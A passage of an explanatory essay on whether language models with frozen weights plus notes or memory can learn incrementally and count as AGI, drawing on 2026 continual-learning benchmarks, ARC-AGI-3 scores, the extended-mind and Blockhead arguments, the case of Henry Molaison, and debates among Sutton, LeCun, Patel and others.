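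The playbook's success also fell almost to zero by ten steps, but not necessarily because of a failure of memory. A 46.5% success rate over three steps corresponds to succeeding at each step 77.5% of the time (0.775³ ≈ 0.465). At that rate, a model would complete only about 8% of ten-step chains (0.775¹⁰ ≈ 0.08), even if it forgot nothing.

The paper concludes that no method handles every kind of change well, and that rewriting prompts is usually not enough. It warns that the results come from a single small model and may differ for larger models or for models that reason before they answer. This limitation matters especially for the prompt methods, which depend on how well a model can write and follow advice.

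### Separating experience from ability

A strong model may do well on the last task in a series without having learned anything from the others. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice on the same tasks. In the stateful run, the system keeps its history or notes from one task to the next. In the stateless run, it starts afresh every time. The gain is the difference between the two average rewards, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

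gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward)/(maximum reward − stateless reward)

For example, one series has 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it doesn't use. Suppose it needs 12 queries when it starts fresh and 6 when it remembers how the database works. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and if the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50%. Halfway through the series the database changes, so the system also has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

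The benchmark has 301 tasks in six series like this one. The other five involve fixing a shared body of code, mapping radio transmitters, forecasting sales, estimating patients' survival and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In each series the tasks share some hidden structure that a model couldn't have learned in training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

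Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems, all with frozen weights, and ran most of them five times. The table shows eight of these systems, with 95% confidence intervals for their gains.

| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long histories | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
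| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a searchable memory | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE playbook | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

All 12 systems gained something on average, so frozen models can improve with experience, but even the best captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. That system improved clearly at forecasting sales and mapping transmitters, but hardly at all at poker, coding or survival estimates. The researchers often saw models stick to early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong.

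Asawa and colleagues stress that keeping the whole history beat systems designed to manage memory. That is fair for ACE and for the models' own notes, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history. The series were also short, at 12 to 120 tasks each. Memory systems exist mainly for work too long for the context window, and these tests included little such work.

The newest models might do much better, but the benchmark has no scores for them. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, with slightly recalculated figures and a top gain of 24.1%. It also had no human scores, although Snorkel AI was helping to prepare them for some tasks. Without human scores, nobody can tell whether a person would gain much more than 25%.

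The order of the tasks also affects what a test can detect. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses series in which later tasks can reuse specific parts of earlier ones. For instance, an agent might write a program to clean up dates and later need it for a larger program. The paper compares these with naive series, which are not designed to ensure reuse. Both kinds cover coding, research and language tasks.

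The naive series revealed little difference between good and bad memory designs, as one would expect if there was little worth remembering. The planned series showed clearer differences in how well the designs learned new things. On naive series and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. A planned series can therefore show that a system can reuse its experience, but it probably overstates how much experience would help in a job where useful lessons are rarer and harder to recognise.

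*SCLATE* (September 2026) reports more favourable results for external memory over 30 simulated working days. It tested ten models with different memories and harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its context, runs its tools and stores its files. For all ten models, every memory set-up beat no memory in the same harness. However, no memory system was best for every model, and adding a separate memory system to the harness's own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), which also kept the weights frozen, still describes continual learning as a key challenge for current harnesses.

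*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares weight updates with notes, but only on small models, and the other benchmarks test only frozen weights. It is therefore too early to say whether weight updates work better than notes for a frontier model.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests a shorter kind of learning. It puts a system in a simple turn-based game with no instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 environments. Each game has several levels, and the score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes:

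level score = (human actions/AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. Later levels count for more.

When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The ARC Prize first reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April it revised its results to give 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose quickly.

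| Model, 2026 | ARC Prize's own harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3%, by OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra scored best at "max" reasoning effort with the Standard harness and at "high" with the Provider Adapter. At "high" on both, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a larger gap than the one between its best scores.

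The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the model could carry from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, a model that worked out that blue tiles open doors would have to write this down or risk working it out again. The scoring formula squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, which increases the penalty for such repetition. A system that solved every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63% ((1/1.26)² ≈ 0.63). The Standard score therefore doesn't mean that Astra failed at more than a third of the games.

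OpenAI had found a similar effect with its previous model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action, and that keeping it and summarising old context brought the score to 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold improvement, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

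A harness can also contain help from the people who wrote it. With a harness that researchers had built by hand for one known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet rules out harnesses of this kind but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test. That distinction seems sensible, because preserving a model's reasoning doesn't give it information about how any particular game works.

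The scores are strong evidence that frozen models can now learn new rules quickly without a human running the process. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. On a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. OpenAI released Astra even later, so some of its progress may also come from practice.

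According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize also cautions that closed and predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. The benchmark doesn't test retention either, which matters more for the argument about incremental learning. The Standard harness keeps a model's notes for only one environment, and a model could score 100% even if it couldn't play the same game again a week later.

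Epoch AI's test based on the game *Earthborne Rangers* comes closer to measuring this. An agent normally plays it ten times and is told that only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to explore. When the agent's context fills up, the software condenses it, and the agent can keep specific information only in its notes. But all ten playthroughs are one continuous run, so the agent never has to resume the game in a new session.

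## Which system is meant, and whether it matters how it learns

Better software around a model can raise its score on an unfamiliar game without changing the model's weights. One person may say that the model learned nothing, and another that the system, meaning the model and the software together, learned a great deal. Both may agree about everything that happened, because they are describing different things.

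### Three candidates for the learner

Suppose that the model in Priya's shop saves her rule about refunds over $200 in its notes, and that six months later the developer trains a new release on records that include the conversation. Whether the AI learned the rule depends on what "the AI" refers to:

- The weights in use on Monday never learn it.
- The weights, the notes and the software that fetches the notes, taken together, learn it on Monday.
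- The developer's series of releases learns it six months later.

The choice also affects how many learners there are. A company can use the same weights to serve a florist and a hospital. Counting only the weights as the learner gives one system that learns nothing from either customer, while counting the notes as well gives two systems that have learned different things.

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system rather than the model alone. Developers often don't disclose how a product works inside, and its parts may be hard to separate cleanly. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. They add that having separate parts is not unusual, since the human brain has them too.

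Burnell and colleagues admit that this approach has drawbacks. A model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness around it, which they compare to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events ends up measuring its ability to search. At the very least, they say, the people in the comparison group should have the same tools.

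That rule works fairly well for notes. Accountants keep files on their clients, so it is fair to compare an accountant who has her files with a model that has its notes. A test of learning can reasonably allow a system's own notes but block internet search, because the notes contain only what the system picked up in its work, while the internet contains answers that other people found.

Others think only the core model counts. Pagidyala, in *Continuous Learning In LLMs Is An Oxymoron*, calls fine-tuning "scheduled software patching at industrial scale" and compares memory tools to prosthetics around a frozen core. Pagidyala co-founded Aigo, so he shares Voss's commercial interest.

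"Patching" describes well how a series of releases improves, because employees choose the data, start the training and check the result. The series learns by itself only if it includes those employees, and a learner that includes hundreds of people obviously learns continually. By that standard, a publisher that updates an encyclopedia every year would also be a continual learner.

Notes are harder to dismiss, because a model can write them without anyone's help. Pagidyala objects that the learning disappears at the end of a session because "nothing durable was formed internally". A saved note is durable, so his objection holds only if notes don't count as internal. The model's fixed core doesn't rule out learning, since the program that tracked a drifting price learned while following a fixed rule. Whether notes count as internal depends on whether they are as closely connected to the rest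 of the system as that program's estimate was to its rule.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people since Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a mind can include things outside the body. In one of their examples, Tetris players can rotate a falling shape in their heads, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to choose the button. They often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. We would call a brain implant that did the same job part of their thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

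Their better-known example is about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, who keeps the address in a notebook, also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there, although nothing inside his head would have been different. Two copies of a language model with the same weights but different notes can differ in the same way.

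The standard objections point to differences between Otto and Inga. Some of these matter more for a language model than for Otto:

| Objection | Clark and Chalmers's reply | A language model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could take the notebook away | A surgeon could tamper with Inga's memory, or she could drink too much | A company can delete the notes, but it can also withdraw the model |
| Otto can't read it in the dark or take it into the shower | Inga's beliefs don't vanish when she sleeps, and what counts is having the information when she needs it | A search can miss a note at the moment it matters |
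| Otto's link to his notebook is slow and narrow | Someone whose brain had a poor link to its own memory would still have beliefs | The model can read a note quickly, but only if it is in the context window |
| Otto has to see the entry, while Inga just remembers | This assumes that the notebook is outside his mind, which is the point in dispute | Notes reach the model through the same window as a stranger's message |

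Clark and Chalmers concede that the brain alone, which people can take anywhere, is of interest in its own right. The same is true of a bare model. But they think reliable access matters more than location, and they list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information in it easily, he trusts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it at some point in the past. They are less sure that the last feature is necessary.

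Notes that the software pastes into every session come close to meeting these conditions. A searchable memory may not, because the search has to find the right entry. Clark and Chalmers say that a personal organiser is less clearly part of its owner's beliefs if he often acts without checking it. Priya's rule is likewise less clearly part of a model's beliefs if the model pays a refund without reading the rule in its files. A note that an attacker planted would also fail the last condition, since the model never accepted it. So whether notes count as part of a model's memory depends largely on how well its memory system works.

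However, the argument is about beliefs, not skills. Otto can store an address in his notebook, but written instructions for the front crawl won't teach him to swim. Written advice may do more for a language model, which acts by producing text, but only experiments can show how much. Otto also has to remember that he owns a notebook, which he does through a habit that his illness has spared. A model relies on software to fetch its notes or prompt it to look for them.

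### What a system does and how it does it

Many philosophers would call Clark and Chalmers's reasoning about Otto functionalist. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a memory or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what brings it about, how it interacts with other mental states, and what it leads someone to do. On this view, a silicon brain could have beliefs if its states were connected in the right way.

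The functional criterion in arguments about AGI is closer to behaviorism than to functionalism, despite its name. Behaviorism explains the mind in terms of how someone behaves or would behave. A functionalist could accept a silicon mind and still reject a system that behaved just like a person, if its memory was connected to its reasoning in the wrong way. So a functionalist doesn't have to say that a frozen model with notes is intelligent.

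In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. A shop's till shows the difference:

| Level | Question | Answer for a till |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it work out, and why? | The total price, so that the customer pays the right amount |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow? | It adds the digits from right to left and carries |
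| Implementational | What physically carries out the steps? | Gears or a chip |

Burnell and colleagues cite Marr to explain that their framework is about what a system accomplishes. Almost nobody in the argument about language models thinks AGI has to be made of a particular material. Voss's requirement that the core model must change is about the algorithmic level, meaning the steps a system uses to produce its answers. A learner that changes its weights and a frozen copy that receives the whole history each time give the same answers by different steps. Someone who calls only one of them intelligent must think the steps can matter even when the answers are identical.

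### A machine that only looks things up

There is a good argument that they can. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that has an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. Beforehand, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

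The machine has a sensible answer to anything the judge might say, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant because he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior.

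Block's machine would also pass tests of learning. Its list includes conversations in which the judge explains a new card game and then plays it, so the machine could play correctly without having learned anything. A longer list could cover a week of conversation in which the judge teaches something on Monday and tests it on Friday. If the machine is a problem for people who judge intelligence by performance, it is equally a problem for critics who propose tests of lasting memory.

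Nobody could build Block's machine. Block cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows it isn't intelligent.

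A frozen language model resembles the machine in some ways. Its developers fix it in advance, it responds to the whole conversation so far, and its knowledge goes out of date unless someone updates it. But it can't be a list of stored answers. A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each holds about 4.3 × 10¹¹ bits. Even if it used all of them to store answers, it would have less than one bit for every 2,000 of Block's 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, and far less for whole conversations. It has to produce its answers from something much more compact, such as general patterns and procedures.

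This appeal to compression has two weaknesses. One is that a compact program can be unintelligent. Block's example is Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist, which had only about 200 lines of code and worked by spotting keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

The reply also depends on how the model works. Block discusses a proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to count a system as intelligent only if it gives sensible answers without needing explosively more computation as the task gets longer. Block says that anyone who adds this condition concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the system. Defenders of language models who argue from compression can't also say that inner workings are irrelevant.

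Another reply is that language models can generalise to new inputs. Block's machine would also give good answers to new questions, but a person had already thought of each answer. In contrast, nobody had written down the conclusions a model drew when Lampinen and colleagues gave it statements in nonsense words. Models do sometimes repeat memorised text or follow superficial patterns in their examples, so the comparison with a lookup table fits some of their answers better than others.

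Block therefore partly supports the critics. If he is right, performance can't define intelligence, though it can still be very good evidence of it, since nobody could build a lookup table that would pass a long and varied test. But he doesn't say that an intelligent system must keep updating itself. He says that a system can be intelligent without knowing about current events, and that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He also imagines programmers who keep adding conversations to the table forever, so that the machine is constantly updated but still only looks things up.

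### Henry Molaison's lost memory

The case of Henry Molaison bears on whether a system must still be able to learn or whether having learned in the past is enough. In September 1953, a surgeon removed tissue from both sides of the 27-year-old American's brain to relieve severe epilepsy. The tissue included much of the hippocampus, which people need to form new conscious memories. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes what happened to him, referring to him only as "H.M."

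He could keep a three-figure number in mind for several minutes, but he forgot it as soon as he turned to something else. He reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. Half an hour after eating lunch with Milner, he couldn't remember having eaten. When she tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953.

His IQ, however, was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. Scoville and Milner suggest that he did slightly better because he was less drowsy. Extensive tests found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning, but he scored only 67 on a separate memory scale. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that his IQ stayed much the same, at 116 when he was 44 and 112 in his early seventies, but argues that his language was impaired.

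Molaison in 1955 was like a frozen language model in some respects. His knowledge mostly stopped at a certain date, and he could reason about what was in front of him but lost it when his attention moved on. His case suggests the following argument:

1. Molaison had general intelligence after the operation.
2. He could not learn anything that lasted.
3. General intelligence therefore does not require lasting learning.

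One reply is that he owed his intelligence to 27 years of earlier learning. That is surely true, but it helps the defenders of language models more than the critics. It requires only that a system has learned at some time, not that it can learn now, and a pretrained model meets that requirement. A critic could say that childhood gives a person something that pretraining can't give a model. That may be right, but it is an objection to how developers train the model rather than to freezing it afterwards.

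Another reply is that the second premise is false. In one experiment, Milner asked Molaison to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. MIT News' *An unforgettable life* reports that he gradually improved, although he never remembered having done the task before. He still had the skill nearly a year later. In 1966 he also drew a floor plan of his house, which he had moved to after the operation. Suzanne Corkin, a neuroscientist who studied him for decades, thinks the undamaged parts of his brain had gradually absorbed the layout.

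Molaison's improvement at the tracing task shows that experience was still changing his brain in lasting ways, which is enough to make the second premise false as it stands. It doesn't show that a skill can do without conscious knowledge, because, as *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out, he received spoken instructions every time he did the task and could use them.

This reply helps critics because it means that Molaison was not a frozen system. It helps Voss less, because Molaison fell far short of the quick, integrated learning that Voss requires. If Molaison still had general intelligence, Voss's full requirement is too strong. There is also no evidence that his good reasoning scores depended on the slow learning he retained.

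Critics' best reply is that Molaison couldn't live independently. Ten months after his family moved house, he still hadn't learned the new address and couldn't be trusted to find his way home alone. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even if he had used it the day before. Corkin (2013) says in *Who Was H.M.?* that his family and later the staff of his nursing home remembered what he had eaten and what medication he needed. Even before the operation, epilepsy had left him unable to work, so his amnesia wasn't the only reason he needed help, but it clearly explains these examples.

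An IQ test takes place in a single session, so it is bad at detecting this kind of problem. Another of Scoville and Milner's patients was a 47-year-old doctor with an IQ of 122. After a similar operation, he failed to recognise drawings he had made half an hour earlier. He believed he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been there for six weeks. Even without the severe mental illness for which he had the operation, a doctor with such a memory couldn't follow a patient's progress from one appointment to the next.

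None of this means that Molaison was unintelligent, since an intelligent person can still be unable to do many jobs. But an AGI is supposed to have the full breadth of human ability. If that includes ordinary work over weeks and months, Molaison's case supports the need for lasting memory, though it doesn't show where that memory has to be. Corkin says that the people and records around him could not replace what he had lost, but he had much less control over them than Otto had over his notebook. A model that reliably found its own notes would be in a better position than Molaison was.

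### What each side has to assume

To get from the fact that a language model's weights are frozen to the conclusion that it isn't an AGI, a critic needs three assumptions:

1. The learner is the weights alone, so notes don't count.
2. Performing just as well by other means is not enough.
3. The system must be able to learn now, however much it learned in training.

Voss builds these assumptions into his definition, but anyone who rejects one of them can agree that the weights are frozen and still reject the conclusion. Block's machine gives some support to the second assumption, but a critic would still have to explain why a model that reads its own note about refunds is more like a machine reciting a programmer's answer than like a person remembering a rule.

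A critic could instead argue from performance. She could count the notes as part of the system and accept any learning mechanism, but claim that such systems still fail at work that depends on remembering. She would then need only evidence from long tasks and the assumption that an AGI must be able to do such work. Her conclusion would apply only to systems like those she had tested, and might not hold for one with better memory.

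People who say that a frozen model can be an AGI usually have to count its notes and software as part of the system. They then also have to count failures of those parts as the system's failures, such as a search that misses Priya's rule. They must also assume that the notes work well enough for the system to keep up with a competent adult over months of work.

The alternative is that general intelligence doesn't require lasting memory, which is the conclusion of the argument from Molaison's case. But then a system could count as an AGI even if someone had to tell it every morning what it had done the day before.

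## Whether lacking incremental learning puts a system off the path to AGI

Even if the critics are right that an AGI must keep learning, and that a frozen model with notes doesn't do it well enough, language models could still be on the path to AGI as an early stage, a component or a tool. The Wright brothers' 1902 glider had no engine, but a year later they put one on a similar machine and made a powered flight. Neither the engine nor the wind tunnel in which they had tested wing shapes could fly by itself, but both helped to produce the aeroplane.

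Some technologies that lack a necessary feature can't be developed into ones that have it. People flew in balloons for more than a century before the first aeroplane, and no improvement to a balloon would have turned it into one. Critics need a reason to think that language models are more like balloons than gliders, which lacked engines but did lead to the aeroplane.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument is:

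1. No system without incremental learning is an AGI.
2. Today's language models lack incremental learning.
3. Nobody can add incremental learning to a system of this kind.
4. Therefore, no system that anyone develops from a language model will be an AGI.

Voss's objections to the usual remedies don't establish premise 3. Voss also doesn't address methods such as self-distillation and sparse memory, which have let fairly small models learn new material with little forgetting.

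Sutton is just as critical of language models, but he gives a reason to doubt the premise. According to Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a modification of ordinary training. If he is right, engineers can fix one of the main faults that Voss treats as permanent. But Sutton doesn't expect a small patch to be enough. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" and a thorough reworking.

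The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more optimistic. It points out that current models have huge memories in both their weights and their context windows, but no way to transfer information between them. If recent techniques for this transfer work at scale, and no other major obstacle appears, the path to AGI may be shorter than people expect. Both conditions are demanding, but nobody has shown that either is impossible to meet.

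The words "of this kind" are also ambiguous. If a developer attaches a module that keeps updating its own weights, one person may say that the language model can now learn, and another that the result is no longer a language model. The second description makes premise 3 true by definition. It is more useful to ask how much of the finished system's ability would come from the language model. Voss raises a version of this question when he complains that the tail is wagging the dog, because developers add so many fixes that he wonders how much the LLM itself contributes. The LLM contributes a great deal to today's assistants, since it has to read any stored notes and write the reply to the customer.

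### Four meanings of "off the path"

People who say that language models are off the path may mean any of four things, and each needs different support:

| Claim | What it takes to establish it |
|---|---|
| Today's model is not an AGI | An AGI must learn incrementally, and the model doesn't |
| No extension of the model will be an AGI | The same, and nobody can add incremental learning |
| Work on language models delays AGI | The same money and people would have produced AGI sooner by another route |
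| Language models will supply only a part of an AGI | The other parts have to come from elsewhere |

These claims are largely independent. Work on language models could delay AGI and still eventually lead to it. A model that supplies only part of an AGI system is on the path in the ordinary sense, as the Wrights' engine was on the path to the airplane.

Patel accepts the claim about today's models but doubts that it applies to systems built on them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that companies wouldn't have to build special training environments for so many skills if their models had the "core of learning" that an actual AGI must have. But he has also argued that developers could use language models as a foundation for learning from experience.

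### Starting from a language model

Patel put that view to Sutton in a September 2025 interview, published as *Richard Sutton*. Sutton doesn't want to build on language models, even though he estimates that they amount to a quarter of intelligence. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes his alternative, a design in which every component learns continually, so it couldn't include a frozen model.

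Sutton's main objection is that a language model has no goal. Without one, he argues, nothing it says is right or wrong, so it can't have prior knowledge, which he defines as an initial belief about the truth. Patel replied that models trained with reinforcement learning had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they apparently had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that doing mathematics means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience.

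Despite that difference, imitation can be a useful place to start. An agent that gets a reward only when it succeeds must first succeed by chance before it has anything to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. A beginner that acts at random and succeeds once in a million tries therefore needs a million attempts, while one that has learned to imitate people and succeeds once in fifty needs 50, even if the imitation gave it no goal of its own.

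DeepMind faced this problem with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The game was too complex for AlphaStar to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, so DeepMind first trained it to imitate human players. This example comes from *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 forum essay that is otherwise very critical of language models.

Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. Patel asked why developers couldn't begin with human knowledge and then switch to learning from experience. Sutton agreed that they could, and said "there's never any reason why that has to be bad". But he said that in practice it has always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked into the approach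 they started with.

With this, Sutton largely concedes that language models could be extended into learners. His remaining claim is about researchers' habits, and it supports the charge of delay. Go gives him a good precedent. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat it. But DeepMind developed AlphaGo Zero from AlphaGo and kept the combination of neural networks and tree search, so AlphaGo was still a stage on the way, even though the human games turned out to be unnecessary. Patel later replied to Sutton that learning by imitation and learning from experience are continuous and complementary.

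### Objections to scaling alone

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is often cited as one of the critics. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." This doesn't rule out getting there by adding something to LLMs. His main complaint is that a system that has to predict every word or pixel uses computation on details that don't matter. He would have it predict a compressed description instead, so that when a cup rolls off a table, it predicts a broken cup without working out where each piece will land. A second system would take actions and learn from their consequences.

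His complaint about prediction would apply just as well to a language model whose weights changed every day. He may be right that language models need a different kind of training, but that would do little to support the argument from incremental learning.

The 2025 forum essay does rest on learning, and in particular on its speed. It generously assumes that a professional StarCraft player has spent two-thirds of every day on the game from birth to the age of 35, which comes to about 23 years of practice. AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of play against itself, so it learned more than 2,500 times as slowly. The essay argues that more training can't make up for this:

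- It would take too much electricity. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times what the world generates in a year.
- For many skills the data don't exist. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for example, because they are private.
- Opponents and circumstances change. Some top players thought AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because the same few hundred people kept meeting it and learned how to beat it.

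The comparison with AlphaStar is about how fast a system learns in training, but a language model can be slow to train and still learn quickly in use, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The point about changing opponents is stronger, because a player who comes back next month with a new strategy tests whether the system has kept what it learned. Even so, the essay allows that fundamental new ideas within deep learning could one day fix these faults. It concludes that scaling alone won't produce AGI, which leaves open the possibility of producing AGI by adding a better way of learning to a language model.

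Some people think scaling will be enough. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who calls continual learning a "nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that distracts clever people from their work. He expects larger systems to end up learning in a way that is indistinguishable from how people learn. If he is right, premise 3 doesn't matter, because nobody will need to add incremental learning separately.

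### Whether language models delay AGI

Chollet's remark that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years is hard to check because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Language models did draw researchers and money away from other approaches, but their success also brought in money that might never have gone to AI, and some of it now funds the alternatives. Fortune (2026) describes several companies looking for new ways to make AI learn continuously. Adaption Labs raised $50 million in its first major funding round. Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher at OpenAI, left to found Core Automation, and David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence.

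The delay also depends on how close the alternatives are. According to a Chinese news report, Hu Hanyan's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026), Sutton said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that nobody can build his OaK design yet and that AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years. More money in 2020 might have made the design workable sooner, or the missing ideas might have taken just as long to find.

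Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain from being right:

| Who | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Voss | No extension of a language model will be an AGI | Runs Aigo, which sells an alternative |
| Sutton | Language models are the wrong place to start | Co-founded Oak Lab |
| LeCun | Scaling alone won't reach human level | Founded AMI Labs, which builds models of cause and effect |
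| Chollet | Language models delayed AGI | Co-founded the ARC Prize and Ndea, a lab with a different approach |
| Amodei and Douglas | Language models lead there, and continual learning is solvable | Work for Anthropic |

### Frozen models as research assistants

Even if premise 3 is true, frozen models might help people invent a different system that learns. The models could write the code for experiments, run them and suggest new methods. Sutton's own company could use a language model this way without putting one in its agent.

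The 2025 forum essay argues that a system which can't adapt from a small amount of data can't do research as a human does, because research is one of the most changeable occupations there is. But a frozen model doesn't have to do the whole job. People can keep track of a project over months while models do the parts that take hours or days.

At Anthropic, models already do many of these parts. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Yet the company found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

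These findings are consistent with each other. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast as people would, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

With *f* at 0.26 and *s* at 5, the speed-up is 1/(0.74 + 0.052), or about 1.26. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, and a discovery that would have taken ten years would take about seven and a half. To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half of the work. The formula, known as Amdahl's law, assumes a fixed amount of work, so it leaves out useful experiments that a company runs only because AI has made them cheap. The calculation also counts all of Anthropic's 26% as work done by Claude, although people may still spend a lot of time on work that Claude leads.

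Amodei referred to the same law in February, when he told Patel that coding models made Anthropic perhaps 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. He expects the advantage to grow at an increasing rate as AI takes over more of the steps that still slow the work.

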